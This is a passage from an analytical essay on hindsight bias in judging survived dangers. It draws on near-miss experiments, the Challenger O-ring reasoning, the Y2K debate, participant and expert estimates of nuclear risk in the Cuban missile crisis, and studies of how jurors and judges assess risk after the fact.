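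Suppose that people gave a war a 10% chance and it did not come. There are at least three ways to carry the laboratory results over to this case:

- Reporting an ending in Fischhoff's first experiment multiplied its odds by 1.96 on average. If news of peace did the same for peace, later judges would put the chance of war at about 5%.
- The fall from 40% to 32% in the Nixon study divides the odds by only 1.4. The same division would turn 10% into about 7%.
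- Reading the Nixon line directly at 10% gives 13%.

The experiments therefore leave it open whether people looking back on a survived catastrophe will understate the risk at all.

Hindsight bias may be stronger for a crisis that ended in a settlement than for a danger that never came to a head, because people may see a settlement as a definite outcome and a decade without war as a non-event. When Fischhoff told students that the war in Nepal had ended in a stalemate with a peace settlement, they gave that ending 2.6 times the odds that uninformed students did. The factor was the same for a British victory.

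### How people learn from near misses

A near miss is partly an event, since a storm forms or a seal burns but no disaster follows. People can draw opposite lessons from it, depending on whether they notice that the danger came close or that it did no harm.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested what people learn from near misses. Students and NASA staff read about a space mission and rated its manager's performance. In different versions, the mission succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and higher than the one whose mission had failed.

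This is outcome bias with a further error. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so nothing justified rating those two managers differently. Participants who used the outcome as evidence about a manager's work should also have rated the near miss below the smooth mission, because it exposed a problem that the smooth mission did not. Instead, they seem to have judged the managers by whether their missions ended well.

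In a second experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants made decisions themselves instead of grading someone else's. They operated a simulated Mars rover day by day, with data on the risk of wheel failure, and the students among them could earn money. The group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses took more risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the *calculated* risk, which a person can work out from the statistics, from the *felt* risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems. They argue that past escapes lower the felt risk even when the statistics are the same.

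Whether the extra risk was a mistake depends on whether the stated probability of failure already took the earlier drives into account. If it did, those drives gave no reason to change it. But a participant who suspected that the engineers had ignored the earlier drives could reasonably have lowered the figure a little.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people given information about past near misses chose less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional risk experts and the general public showed the effect.

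A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. If a house survives a storm undamaged, its owner may conclude that the house was strong enough, or she may notice that a falling tree missed the roof by a metre. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first a *resilient* near miss and the second a *vulnerable* one. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared the two in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that *almost* occurred took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of experience of the hazard.

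Someone describing a past danger can therefore change how others respond to it without changing any fact about how close it came to disaster. That matters for a retrospective panel, whose members will know most near misses only from other people's accounts. However, these experiments mostly measured what people would do about the next hazard, and did not measure how likely people thought the earlier one had been to end that way. Dillon thinks near misses change how people picture the danger and its consequences, rather than their estimate of its likelihood. If so, a panel asked for a probability could be less affected than one asked how dangerous the period had been.

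*Interpreting near misses*, published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health professionals, overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. The 2012 experiments show that describing a near miss differently can reverse the effect, and evidence from real hurricanes is less clear. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina, where people had evacuated, and struck North Carolina instead. When Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave again. Residents deciding whether to flee have a forecast, neighbours and official orders to consider, while participants reading a short scenario have little besides the near miss.

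Engineers can use near misses in a way that doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. *The fair reward problem* (2019) discusses grading each incident at a nuclear plant by its *conditional probability of an accident*, the probability that the incident would have become an accident given how far it had already gone. A higher probability means a nearer miss. Suppose an industry has ten near misses in twenty years, and that in each the last safeguard had a 5% chance of failing. The expected number of accidents is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, or one every forty years, even though the actual number was zero. Hindsight bias can still affect the 5% figure, because somebody has to estimate it after learning that the safeguard held.

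### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Engineers had found O-rings eroded by hot gas after earlier flights, but those flights had all returned safely.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how officials had reasoned about O-ring damage. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until it was cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

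Feynman objected that this reversed the meaning of "safety factor". A bridge with a safety factor of three is built to carry three times the expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and the bridge had no safety factor. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, so any erosion was a warning that the joint was not working as intended.

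Officials also had a mathematical model that agreed with the observed erosion. But its designers had fitted a curve to scattered data, and some of the points lay at twice the value of the curve. Even without any other uncertainty in the model, erosion twice as deep as predicted was therefore plausible. Gas had also blown past rings that had not eroded all the way through, so the depth of erosion was an incomplete measure of the danger.

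It is easy to see how a safe flight with a damaged seal could pass for good news. Suppose an engineer thinks a joint is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound joint erodes on 1% of flights and never fails. A flawed one erodes without failing on 27% of flights and fails on 3%. The risk on the next flight is then 1.5%, half of the 3%. Now a flight returns safely with an eroded seal:

- **If the engineer counts only the safe return**, the probability that the joint is flawed falls from 50% to 49%, and the risk on the next flight falls very slightly.
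- **If the engineer also counts the erosion**, the probability that the joint is flawed rises to 96% (0.27/0.28), and the risk on the next flight nearly doubles, to 2.9%.

These figures are invented, but the example shows that treating a near miss as a success both loses information and turns a strong warning into a slight reassurance.

Even a run of flights without any damage would have been weak evidence of safety. According to Feynman, estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The first 24 missions had a 79% chance of all returning safely if the engineers were right, and were almost certain to do so if the managers were. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have raised the probability that the managers were right from 50% to only 56% after those flights. The loss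 of *Challenger* on the 25th mission was a thousand times more probable under the engineers' estimate than under the managers'.

Feynman compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". If the player spins the cylinder of a six-chamber revolver before each shot, the risk stays at one in six. If she spins it only once, the risk rises to one in five on the second shot. Survival should reassure her only if she was unsure whether the gun was loaded.

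Feynman knew which part had failed, which could have introduced hindsight bias, but his argument about the bridge does not depend on the explosion. He also found that rules had slackened in much the same way for the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on the last flight. Inspectors had discovered cracks in turbine blades. Under the aviation authority's practice, a crack counted as a failure, but the shuttle programme came to count only a complete fracture, so by its definition no engine had ever failed.

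The finding about the engines counts against the officials because it shows that an investigator could detect the slackening without a disaster to reveal it. It also shows that slackening does not reliably predict which part will fail. Investigators who look only at failed parts will see accepted warnings behind each failure and miss the accepted warnings that were not followed by failure.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalization of deviance* for what happens when an organisation repeatedly breaks a safety rule and no disaster follows. The breach eventually becomes normal practice, without anyone having decided to be reckless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies and cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

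### Credit for precautions

NASA's damaged seals at least left something to inspect. When precautions prevent a disaster completely, observers may have nothing to show how large the danger was. Let *r* be the probability of disaster without precautions, and *e* the fraction of that risk that the precautions remove. The risk that remains is

remaining risk = *r* × (1 − *e*).

If the risk without precautions is 50% and the precautions remove 98% of it, the remaining risk is 1%. If the risk without precautions is 1% and the precautions are useless, the remaining risk is also 1%. A quiet outcome is equally likely in both cases, so it cannot help anyone tell whether the precautions were essential or a waste of money.

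This problem differs from hindsight bias because a perfectly rational judge would face it too. It also makes the question "how great was the risk?" ambiguous. The question could refer to the risk before the precautions or the risk that remained after them, so panelists who agree on all the facts could still answer 50% or 1%.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Y2K, or millennium, bug. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Organisations worldwide spent an estimated US$300 billion on preparations, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. When the date arrived, little went wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice* lists cash machines that refused service and a video shop that charged a late fee of $91,250 for a tape supposedly borrowed in 1900.

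Sceptics point out that South Korea, Russia and many small businesses made few preparations and escaped serious trouble. If the danger had been large and the repairs had removed it, the unprepared should have suffered much more than the prepared. The sceptics' technical argument is that most software turned out to need no changes or only a simple work-around, as CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* reports. The article quotes J. Greg Hanson, who led the US Air Force's $345 million Y2K programme, as saying that many embedded chips were never at risk because their clocks do not use calendar dates.

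Defenders of the repairs reply that the unprepared were not a fair comparison. Software companies issued patches worldwide, so a business in Seoul that did nothing could still benefit from work done elsewhere. If that is right, the experience of the unprepared shows how little one more country's preparations would have added once others had done theirs, but not what would have happened if nobody had prepared. Within weeks, Robin Guenier, who had led a British campaign to get organisations ready, argued in *Y2K aftermath* (Guenier, 2000) that the risk had been real, and compared the spending to fire insurance. The article's headline described the companies that had skipped the work as "plain lucky".

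Repairs are only partly comparable to insurance. Insurance pays for fire damage but does not prevent fires, so a year without fires is no evidence that it worked or failed. Repairs are more like removing faulty wiring, and an electrician can say afterwards how much of it there was.

Programmers had that kind of evidence, because they could set the clock on a test copy of a system forward to January 2000 and see what broke. Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that programmers in large organisations experienced a huge effort that fixed plenty of bugs. Those bugs are evidence about *r* that does not depend on how quiet the new year was. They show that many systems would have failed, but not how much harm the failures would have done or whether staff could have repaired them quickly afterwards. Many small firms and schools planned to do that, which Quiggin calls "fix on failure".

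Quiggin, an economist, had forecast that there would be few critical problems anywhere, and complained of "vindication, but no credit". His forecast was correct, but someone who expected the repairs to succeed would have made the same one. Testing his view of the danger would have required a forecast of what would happen without the repairs, which nobody could have checked.

The two sides of the Y2K debate disagree less than the usual argument about a hoax suggests. Guenier blamed the media for inventing predictions of falling planes and melting reactors, and described the real risk as failures in many business systems. Quiggin accepted that programmers had fixed real bugs. The evidence indicates that there were many ordinary faults, and gives little support to predictions of a general collapse. It does not establish whether US$300 billion was a sensible amount to spend, because that depends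 on how badly thousands of simultaneous small failures would have interfered with each other.

Some of the repairs also postponed the problem instead of removing it. *The millennium bug*, by Martyn Thomas, describes a technique called *windowing*, in which programmers told a system to place two-digit years below, say, 20 in the 21st century and the rest in the 20th. Such a system would work in 2000 but might misread the date in 2020. Anyone who judged the whole danger by the first week of January 2000 was therefore relying on incomplete evidence.

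Y2K is a fairly easy case to judge, since investigators could compare prepared organisations with unprepared ones and run test systems to see whether they failed. Neither kind of evidence is available for nuclear deterrence. Lewis and Pelopidas (2014) observe in *Too Close for Comfort* that people commonly see the decades since 1945 as an era of successful non-use of nuclear weapons, but nobody can run a test on a copy of the world to find out how much of that success was luck.

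## The Cuban missile crisis as a test case

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed missile bases that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade while his generals pressed for air strikes and an invasion. The crisis eased at the end of the month, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Participants and scholars have since estimated how close the two countries came to war. Their estimates make the crisis the best available check on the Manifold commenter's claim that people have judged its risk without an enormous hindsight bias.

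### What the participants estimated

The best-known estimate of the odds of war is Kennedy's own. His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, reported in a 1965 book that the president had put them "somewhere between one out of three and even". Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, cites both this estimate and much lower ones from Kennedy's advisers. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who met the surviving advisers at Harvard in 1987, gives another estimate in the World Economic Forum's *The Cuban missile crisis at 50* (2012).

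| Who | Estimate | Event | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, president | 33% to 50% | War | Sorensen's 1965 book |
| Robert McNamara, defense secretary | 2% | Nuclear war | The 1987 meeting |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | 1% | War | A 1997 magazine article |
| Douglas Dillon, treasury secretary | About zero | Nuclear war | The 1987 meeting |

These four men sat in the same meetings, yet the highest figure is up to 50 times Bundy's. Some of the gap may be because they had different events in mind, since a war could have begun and ended without nuclear weapons. Hellman acknowledges this problem in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University course handout, but still uses the participants' statements as a range for the chance that the crisis would turn nuclear.

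Retellings have confused the figures further. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) gives Kennedy's range, one in three to even, as his odds of *nuclear* war. The Harvard Gazette (2007) gives the same range as the odds that historians set "in hindsight". A reader of both articles could easily mistake Kennedy's remark for two independent estimates.

Kennedy was killed in November 1963, so he must have given his estimate within about 13 months of the crisis, though possibly after it had ended. The advisers' figures may rest on much older memories. McNamara was recalling in 1987 what he had thought 25 years earlier. In a 1986 book, he had written that at the height of the crisis he feared he "might never live to see another Saturday night". The two recollections are compatible, because a 2% chance of dying within the week would frighten most people, but no one can check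 either against a number written down in 1962.

Hellman warns that participants sometimes had reasons to play down the risk and sometimes to exaggerate it. A high estimate makes the peaceful settlement look like a greater achievement, while a low one suits anyone who had been willing to invade, as Douglas Dillon reluctantly was. He said in 1987 that the stakes were so high that "we thought we might just have to go ahead".

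In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an essay in Time for the twentieth anniversary, several of the advisers come close to admitting to hindsight. They thought the gravest danger had been that events would carry the conflict beyond the leaders' control. In retrospect, they were inclined to believe that both leaders would have done everything possible to prevent this, but they added that nobody near the top had been certain of it at the time. Hindsight bias would be expected to make survivors see a past danger as smaller in this way. The advisers' later view may also be a sound inference from having seen Khrushchev back down.

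### Two questions with one answer

Advisers differ in knowledge and temperament, so comparing one with another cannot isolate the effect of bias. Tetlock and Lebow's *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001) instead compared specialists' answers to two versions of the same question. Seventy-six specialists took part, 26% of those approached.

In the first version, the experts judged when some form of peaceful resolution had become inevitable and estimated, day by day, how likely peace had been. Their estimates formed an *inevitability curve*, which must reach 100% by the end of the crisis. In the second version, they judged when all the more violent alternatives had become impossible and estimated how likely those had been. These estimates formed an *impossibility curve*, which must fall to 0% by the end.

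The crisis was going to end either peacefully or more violently, so on any given day the probabilities of the two outcomes should add up to 100%. An expert who thinks that peace was 70% likely on 27 October is therefore committed to a 30% chance of violence.

The experts' probabilities for peace and violence added up to more than 100%, so they rated violence as more likely when asked about it directly than their answers about peace implied. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, describes the discrepancy as substantial. He rules out tiredness or boredom as the cause because the experts answered the two questions almost side by side and the discrepancy was consistently in one direction.

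Suppose an expert says that peace was 70% likely on 27 October and, a page later, that violence was 45% likely. The two probabilities add up to 115%. A researcher who had asked only the first question would report that the expert put the danger at 30%, while one who had asked only the second would report 45%. The second figure is one and a half times the first, although the expert learned nothing between the two questions.

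A probable reason is that people look for different facts to answer each question. When asked why peace was likely, they think of Kennedy's caution, Khrushchev's fear of war and the secret messages between them. When asked how violence could have come about, they think of the generals, the blockade line and the American spy plane shot down over Cuba. Fischhoff's students also found different facts relevant depending on which ending they were told, but here everyone knew the same ending and only the wording of the question differed.

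The low response rate does not explain why the specialists who replied contradicted themselves. It does make the average height of either curve an unreliable measure of expert opinion, because the three-quarters or so who did not reply may have thought the crisis more or less dangerous than those who did.

A more serious limit is that nobody knows the right number. If the chance of violence on 27 October was 10%, then 30% and 45% are both too high, and the question about peace produced the better answer. If it was 60%, both are too low. The sum proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Tetlock and Lebow also had no comparison group of experts who did not know the outcome, and could hardly have found one. The experiment therefore shows that expert judgments of this danger were inconsistent and depended on framing, but it cannot by itself show that experts rated the danger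 too low.

Lebow draws the stronger lesson that counterfactuals, or "what if" questions about the past, can counter a deep human tendency to see the future as more open than the past. Fischhoff's experiments give some independent support for such a tendency. But "what if" questions may also lead people to see the past as more open than it was, and Tetlock and Lebow found signs of this.

### Three alternative histories, or twelve

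Tetlock and Lebow also tested the effect of having experts first consider three or twelve alternative histories of the crisis. Psychologists call this *unpacking*, because it divides a broad category, such as "a more violent ending", into particular cases. Many experts surprised themselves when they worked through a scenario's implications, which suggests that their theories had not fixed their answers in advance. But the more effort they put into exploring such scenarios, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

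An expert might put the chance of any violent ending to the crisis at 25%. A colleague then asks her about particular endings, such as an air strike that kills Soviet troops, a clash at the blockade line, or a Soviet move against West Berlin. Each has a plausible beginning, and she gives each a 5% chance. If no two endings overlap, three of them add up to 15%, which is within her original estimate. Twelve add up to 60%, even though she never felt she was exaggerating.

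A detailed story also hides how many things have to happen for it to come true. If a path to war has five steps and each has an even chance of following from the last, the whole path has a probability of about 3%. People who picture the steps vividly tend to overestimate this probability.

Considering other endings can reduce individual hindsight bias, but in this case it can also overcorrect. An expert who has considered twelve alternatives may find it hard to explain how war was avoided at all. In the fluency experiments, by contrast, the difficulty of listing ten alternatives made an outcome seem more predictable. Experts who are given ready-made scenarios don't face that difficulty, which may explain the difference, though neither set of experiments tested this.

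Tetlock and Lebow conclude that good judgment means going back and forth between the two ways of asking until the answers agree. The simplest mechanical way to do this is to scale both answers so that they total 100%. The expert who said 70% for peace and 45% for violence would then have 61% and 39%. Her answers would be consistent but not necessarily accurate, because scaling assumes that both were too high by the same proportion, and there is no particular reason to believe that.

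### Who dismisses close calls

Experts also differ in how readily they accept *close-call counterfactuals*, claims that a small change would have produced a very different outcome. In their correlational study, Tetlock and Lebow found that believers in robust nuclear deterrence tended to dismiss such claims about nuclear war. These experts thought fear of retaliation restrains leaders so reliably that a misread signal or a hot-tempered officer would not have been enough to start a nuclear war. Those who disliked ambiguity and preferred settled explanations were the most dismissive.

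Doubting a story of a narrow escape can be rational. An engineer with good evidence that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes is right to doubt that a 10-tonne lorry almost brought it down. If the theory of deterrence rested on equally good evidence, its supporters could fairly discount stories of narrow escapes from nuclear war.

But much of the evidence for robust deterrence is that no nuclear war has happened. Someone who infers from the long peace that deterrence is robust, and then uses that theory to dismiss signs that the peace was lucky, has counted the peace twice. The role of personality is also suspicious, because a dislike of ambiguity is not evidence about the Soviet command system in 1962 and so should not affect how close anyone thinks the world came to war. It could still be a marker of something else, such as being the kind of scholar who takes up deterrence theory.

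Tetlock's earlier paper *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998) suggests that experts apply a double standard. Experts rejected claims that history had almost gone differently when those claims conflicted with their preferred explanation of the past, but accepted such claims when they excused a failed forecast. For example, someone who had predicted that hard-liners would retake control of the Soviet Union could say that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Both habits were stronger among experts with a high need for closure and simplicity. Either habit could be reasonable alone, but it is hard to justify believing that events could easily have gone differently only in cases where one's forecast failed.

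These correlations do not show that believers in deterrence misjudged the danger of 1962. Their opponents could be just as motivated, since a scholar who campaigns against nuclear weapons has reason to welcome every report of a close call. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. If he is right, dismissing a real close call does more harm than believing in a false one. That matters for deciding what to do about the risk, but it is not evidence of how large the risk was.

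### The warheads that nobody detected

For 30 years, American judgments of the crisis did not take into account that the Soviet force in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against troops and ships rather than distant cities. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), nuclear warheads reached the island on 4 October 1962 and stayed until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them there.

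Kennedy's advisers had seriously considered an invasion without this knowledge. Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that most of them, and Kennedy himself, at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. Kennedy's staff prepared a second version of his televised speech announcing that the air force had already carried out the strikes.

McNamara learned of the tactical weapons at a conference in Havana in 1992. According to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55*, written by the conference's organisers, he had already worried in 1962 that a panicky Russian second lieutenant might launch a missile without permission. After the conference, he said that an American invasion would "almost surely" have drawn nuclear fire, forcing a nuclear response. Nye reports that McNamara came to rate the risk much higher than one in 50.

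One fact could change the estimate a lot. Suppose an adviser thought an invasion had a 20% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war. That path would contribute 20% × 5% = 1% to his estimate of the risk of nuclear war. If he then learned of the warheads and raised the 5% to 90%, the same path would contribute 18%, even if he hadn't changed his mind about Kennedy, Khrushchev or the likelihood of an invasion.

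The 90% may be too high. Popular accounts, including the Harvard Gazette's, state that Soviet commanders in Cuba had authority to fire the tactical weapons without further orders from Moscow. But the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, whom Hellman quotes in his course handout, found in Soviet files that the defence ministry had only drafted an order to that effect. It would have let the commander, General Issa Pliyev, use the weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow, but it received only one of the two signatures it needed. Hellman replies that Pliyev almost surely had the *ability* to fire them, because locks that prevent unauthorized use were not yet widespread. Under attack, he might have done so without authority.

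### The submarine B-59

The second discovery took longer to reach the public. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American ships hunting one of them, B-59, dropped practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. The Americans did not know about the torpedo. The submarine's officers kept the episode secret until a Russian journalist published an account in 1995, based on interviews with Vadim Orlov, who had led the radio intercept unit on board. The episode became famous only in 2002, at another conference in Havana, where the director of the National Security Archive said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported.

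The evidence is more complicated than that remark suggests. The National Security Archive (2022), which has gathered documents on the submarines for two decades, gives an account from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four. According to Ketov, B-59 surfaced at night with exhausted batteries, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower. American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and fired their cannon past the boat. Savitsky thought that war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

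Ketov was not on board B-59. Neither Orlov nor the two other crew members whose accounts support the story saw the exchange on the tower. By 1997, Arkhipov was the only living witness to it, and he was unhappy that the story had come out. In his one known public statement, he described the searchlights and the gunfire but did not mention a nuclear order or his own part in stopping it. He said only that a commander *could* have dived by instinct and treated the incident as war, in which case he was authorized to use his weapons. The Archive reads this as implicit confirmation. Arkhipov may also have been a loyal officer trying to say as little as possible about an incident that others had exaggerated.

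Hellman suggests a chance of around 25% that B-59 would have used its torpedo, if the reports are correct, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. This is a rough guess, since two officers are a tiny sample and a shouted order that nobody carried out shows less intent than a considered one. In his 2022 report, Hellman puts the risk that such a crisis would escalate to full-scale nuclear war above 10%, and says that the submarine incident alone justifies this. If the chance of firing was 25%, that requires at least a 40% chance that one nuclear explosion at sea would have led to full-scale war (0.10/0.25). Bundy doubted that leaders would use their largest war plans after a limited exchange, so he would presumably have thought 40% too high.

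### How the estimates moved

The archives changed historians' views of the crisis as well as McNamara's. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, traces how early accounts, mostly by Kennedy's admirers, described a victory won by brilliant crisis management, while later historians described a dangerous draw that owed much to miscalculation, last-minute compromise and luck. McNamara himself eventually said that they "came within a hair's breadth of nuclear war without realizing it".

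Bundy may only appear to be an exception, because he gave his view in 1989, three years before McNamara learned of the tactical weapons and 13 years before the submarine became widely known. After a conference in Moscow revealed how few strategic missiles the Soviet Union had possessed, he told the Los Angeles Times (*A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*) that his view of the crisis had not fundamentally changed. He still thought the risk of nuclear war had been fairly small, though greater than at any other time. The specialists in Tetlock and Lebow's study also gave their answers before the 2002 conference, so most of them had probably never heard of Arkhipov.

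New evidence can therefore raise a survivor's estimate of a past danger, even though hindsight bias should lower it. McNamara revised his estimate of the chance of nuclear war, which depended on warheads that were in Cuba whether or not Washington knew of them. His original 2% may still have been a reasonable reading of the evidence he had. Hellman thinks the advisers should have considered that Cuba might have tactical weapons, because the Soviets had good reason to expect an invasion and could not easily reinforce an island thousands of miles away. If he is right, the evidence available at the time also justified a higher probability than some of them believed, though one still lower than the actual chance.

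The upward revisions do not prove that hindsight bias was absent. Learning about the warheads could have raised McNamara's estimate, while knowing that the crisis ended peacefully still kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. The discoveries may also be a lopsided sample, because alarming ones, such as a torpedo that was nearly fired, get more attention than reassuring ones, such as an order that a minister left unsigned. A fair estimate of the danger in 1962 has to use both kinds of evidence.

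## Experts, courts, groups and AI models as judges of the past

The specialists in Tetlock and Lebow's study knew the Cuban missile crisis well and still contradicted themselves about it. A later panel might include lawyers, philosophers and AI systems as well as historians. Its members would talk to each other and get most of their facts from accounts written after the event. Researchers have looked for hindsight bias in all these kinds of judges and in such accounts, but seldom in judgments of dangers that people survived.

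### Professionals

Trained professionals also show hindsight bias. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists studies that found it in surgeons appraising surgical cases, physicians assessing a diagnosis and nurses evaluating employees.

It is less clear whether expertise reduces the bias. Experts usually start with more accurate estimates, so learning the outcome can shift those estimates less. In the experiments on the sugar content of food, for example, the bias was largest where people's first estimates were worst. But experts are also better at explaining an outcome, and a good explanation makes the outcome seem inevitable.

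In the 1991 meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, the size of hindsight bias depended on how familiar people were with the task. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2014 study by Calvillo and Rutchick in which political knowledge reduced memory distortion in judgments about elections, though memory distortion is only one component of the bias.

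Experience teaches people to correct an error only if they find out they made one. Nobody can tell a historian that her estimate of the risk of war in 1962 was ten points too low. Judges also get little feedback on whether their rulings were right. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed research on how judges decide and concluded that judges do not seem to rely less on mental shortcuts as they gain experience or specialize. Experience may even add new shortcuts. One study they cite found that judges who hear many patent cases develop habits that disfavor patent holders.

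### Jurors and the drawbridge

American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's formula to decide whether a defendant was negligent. Under this formula, the defendant should have taken a precaution if it cost less than the harm from an accident multiplied by the accident's probability. Like a retrospective panel, the court has to estimate that probability as it stood before the accident.

Kamin and Rachlinski based an experiment on the formula, with 76 Stanford students. In their scenario, a city had a drawbridge over a river that usually froze in winter. For $100,000 a year, it could keep an operator on duty through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the probability of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. One group of students heard the evidence as a planning hearing.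 Two other groups heard it as a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The same six witnesses gave almost the same testimony in each version.

The students' probability estimates changed much less than their verdicts. The share who decided against the city was 24% at the hearing, before the flood, and 57% at the trial, after it. Kamin and Rachlinski give separate average estimates for students who voted each way, and combining these gives a mean of about 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trial. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.5, less than the average of 1.96 in Fischhoff's first experiment. Verdicts changed so much because the two means lie on either side of the 10% threshold.

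These means are approximate because a minority of students gave much higher figures than the rest. Some students may also have chosen a verdict first and then a number to match it. Even so, the experiment shows how a bias of a few percentage points could reverse a panel's verdict on whether a past risk had been *acceptable*.

The testimony gave some support to the lower figure. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and a flood also required something to block the bridge. The flood itself was some evidence that this estimate was too low, so some of the four-point rise may not be bias.

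One of the trial groups also heard the judge warn about hindsight and ask jurors to think of all the ways in which events could have gone differently. These instructions made almost no difference. In this group, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of the other trial group. Each group had only about 25 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the successful experiments on considering alternatives had made people state their reasons, while their own jurors only had to think of alternatives. A panel using this remedy should probably have its members write the alternatives down.

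Kamin and Rachlinski also discuss a proposal to split trials in two, so that jurors would judge the defendant's conduct before learning what had happened. They think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but jurors would probably guess from the lawsuit that there had been an accident. The outcome could not be hidden from people asked in 2100 whether humanity had been likely to survive the century, because they would know that it had.

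### Professional judges

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, found a significant hindsight effect among 167 US federal magistrate judges, even though judges have more practice than jurors at disregarding things they know.

The same study shows that judges can misread an outcome even when it is legitimate evidence. About 160 judges estimated how likely it was that a warehouse had been negligent, given that a barrel had escaped from it and injured a bystander. Rachlinski and Wistrich give the correct answer as 8.4%, but more than 40% of the judges gave one above 75%.

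The figures in their review do not produce that answer. According to the review, accidents happen 0.1% of the time when the warehouse is careful and 90% of the time when it is negligent, and it is negligent 1% of the time. On those figures, the probability of negligence would be about 90%, and the judges who said more than 75% would have been right. The review has probably swapped two numbers. If careful handling leads to accidents 1% of the time and negligence occurs 0.1% of the time, the answer is about 8%:

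0.001 × 0.9 ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08.

An ideal judge would then have learned a lot from the accident, raising the probability of negligence from 0.1% to 8%. The judges who said more than 75% greatly overestimated it. They seem to have inferred that accidents usually come from negligence because negligence usually causes accidents. Someone who infers from a long peace that the world must have been safe makes a similar mistake if they ignore how likely that peace would have been in a dangerous world.

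Judges did better in a later set of experiments on police searches. In the United States, police generally need probable cause to search, meaning enough reason to expect to find evidence of a crime. A judge may rule on this before the search, when the police ask for a warrant, or afterwards, when a defendant tries to exclude the evidence. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) gave hypothetical cases to 900 state and federal judges in three experiments. The judges made similar rulings whether or not they knew what the search had found.

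Laypeople appear to find this harder. In a 1989 study by Casper, Benedict and Perry, which Kamin and Rachlinski describe, students and adults called for jury duty judged a lawsuit over an allegedly illegal search. They sided more with the person searched when the police had found nothing, although what a search finds does not affect whether it was legal.

Knowing the result of the search seemed to distort the judges' estimates of what it had been likely to find, but this did not affect their rulings, possibly because judges have many precedents on probable cause. If earlier courts have held that a certain kind of tip justifies a search, a judge can apply that rule without first estimating a probability.

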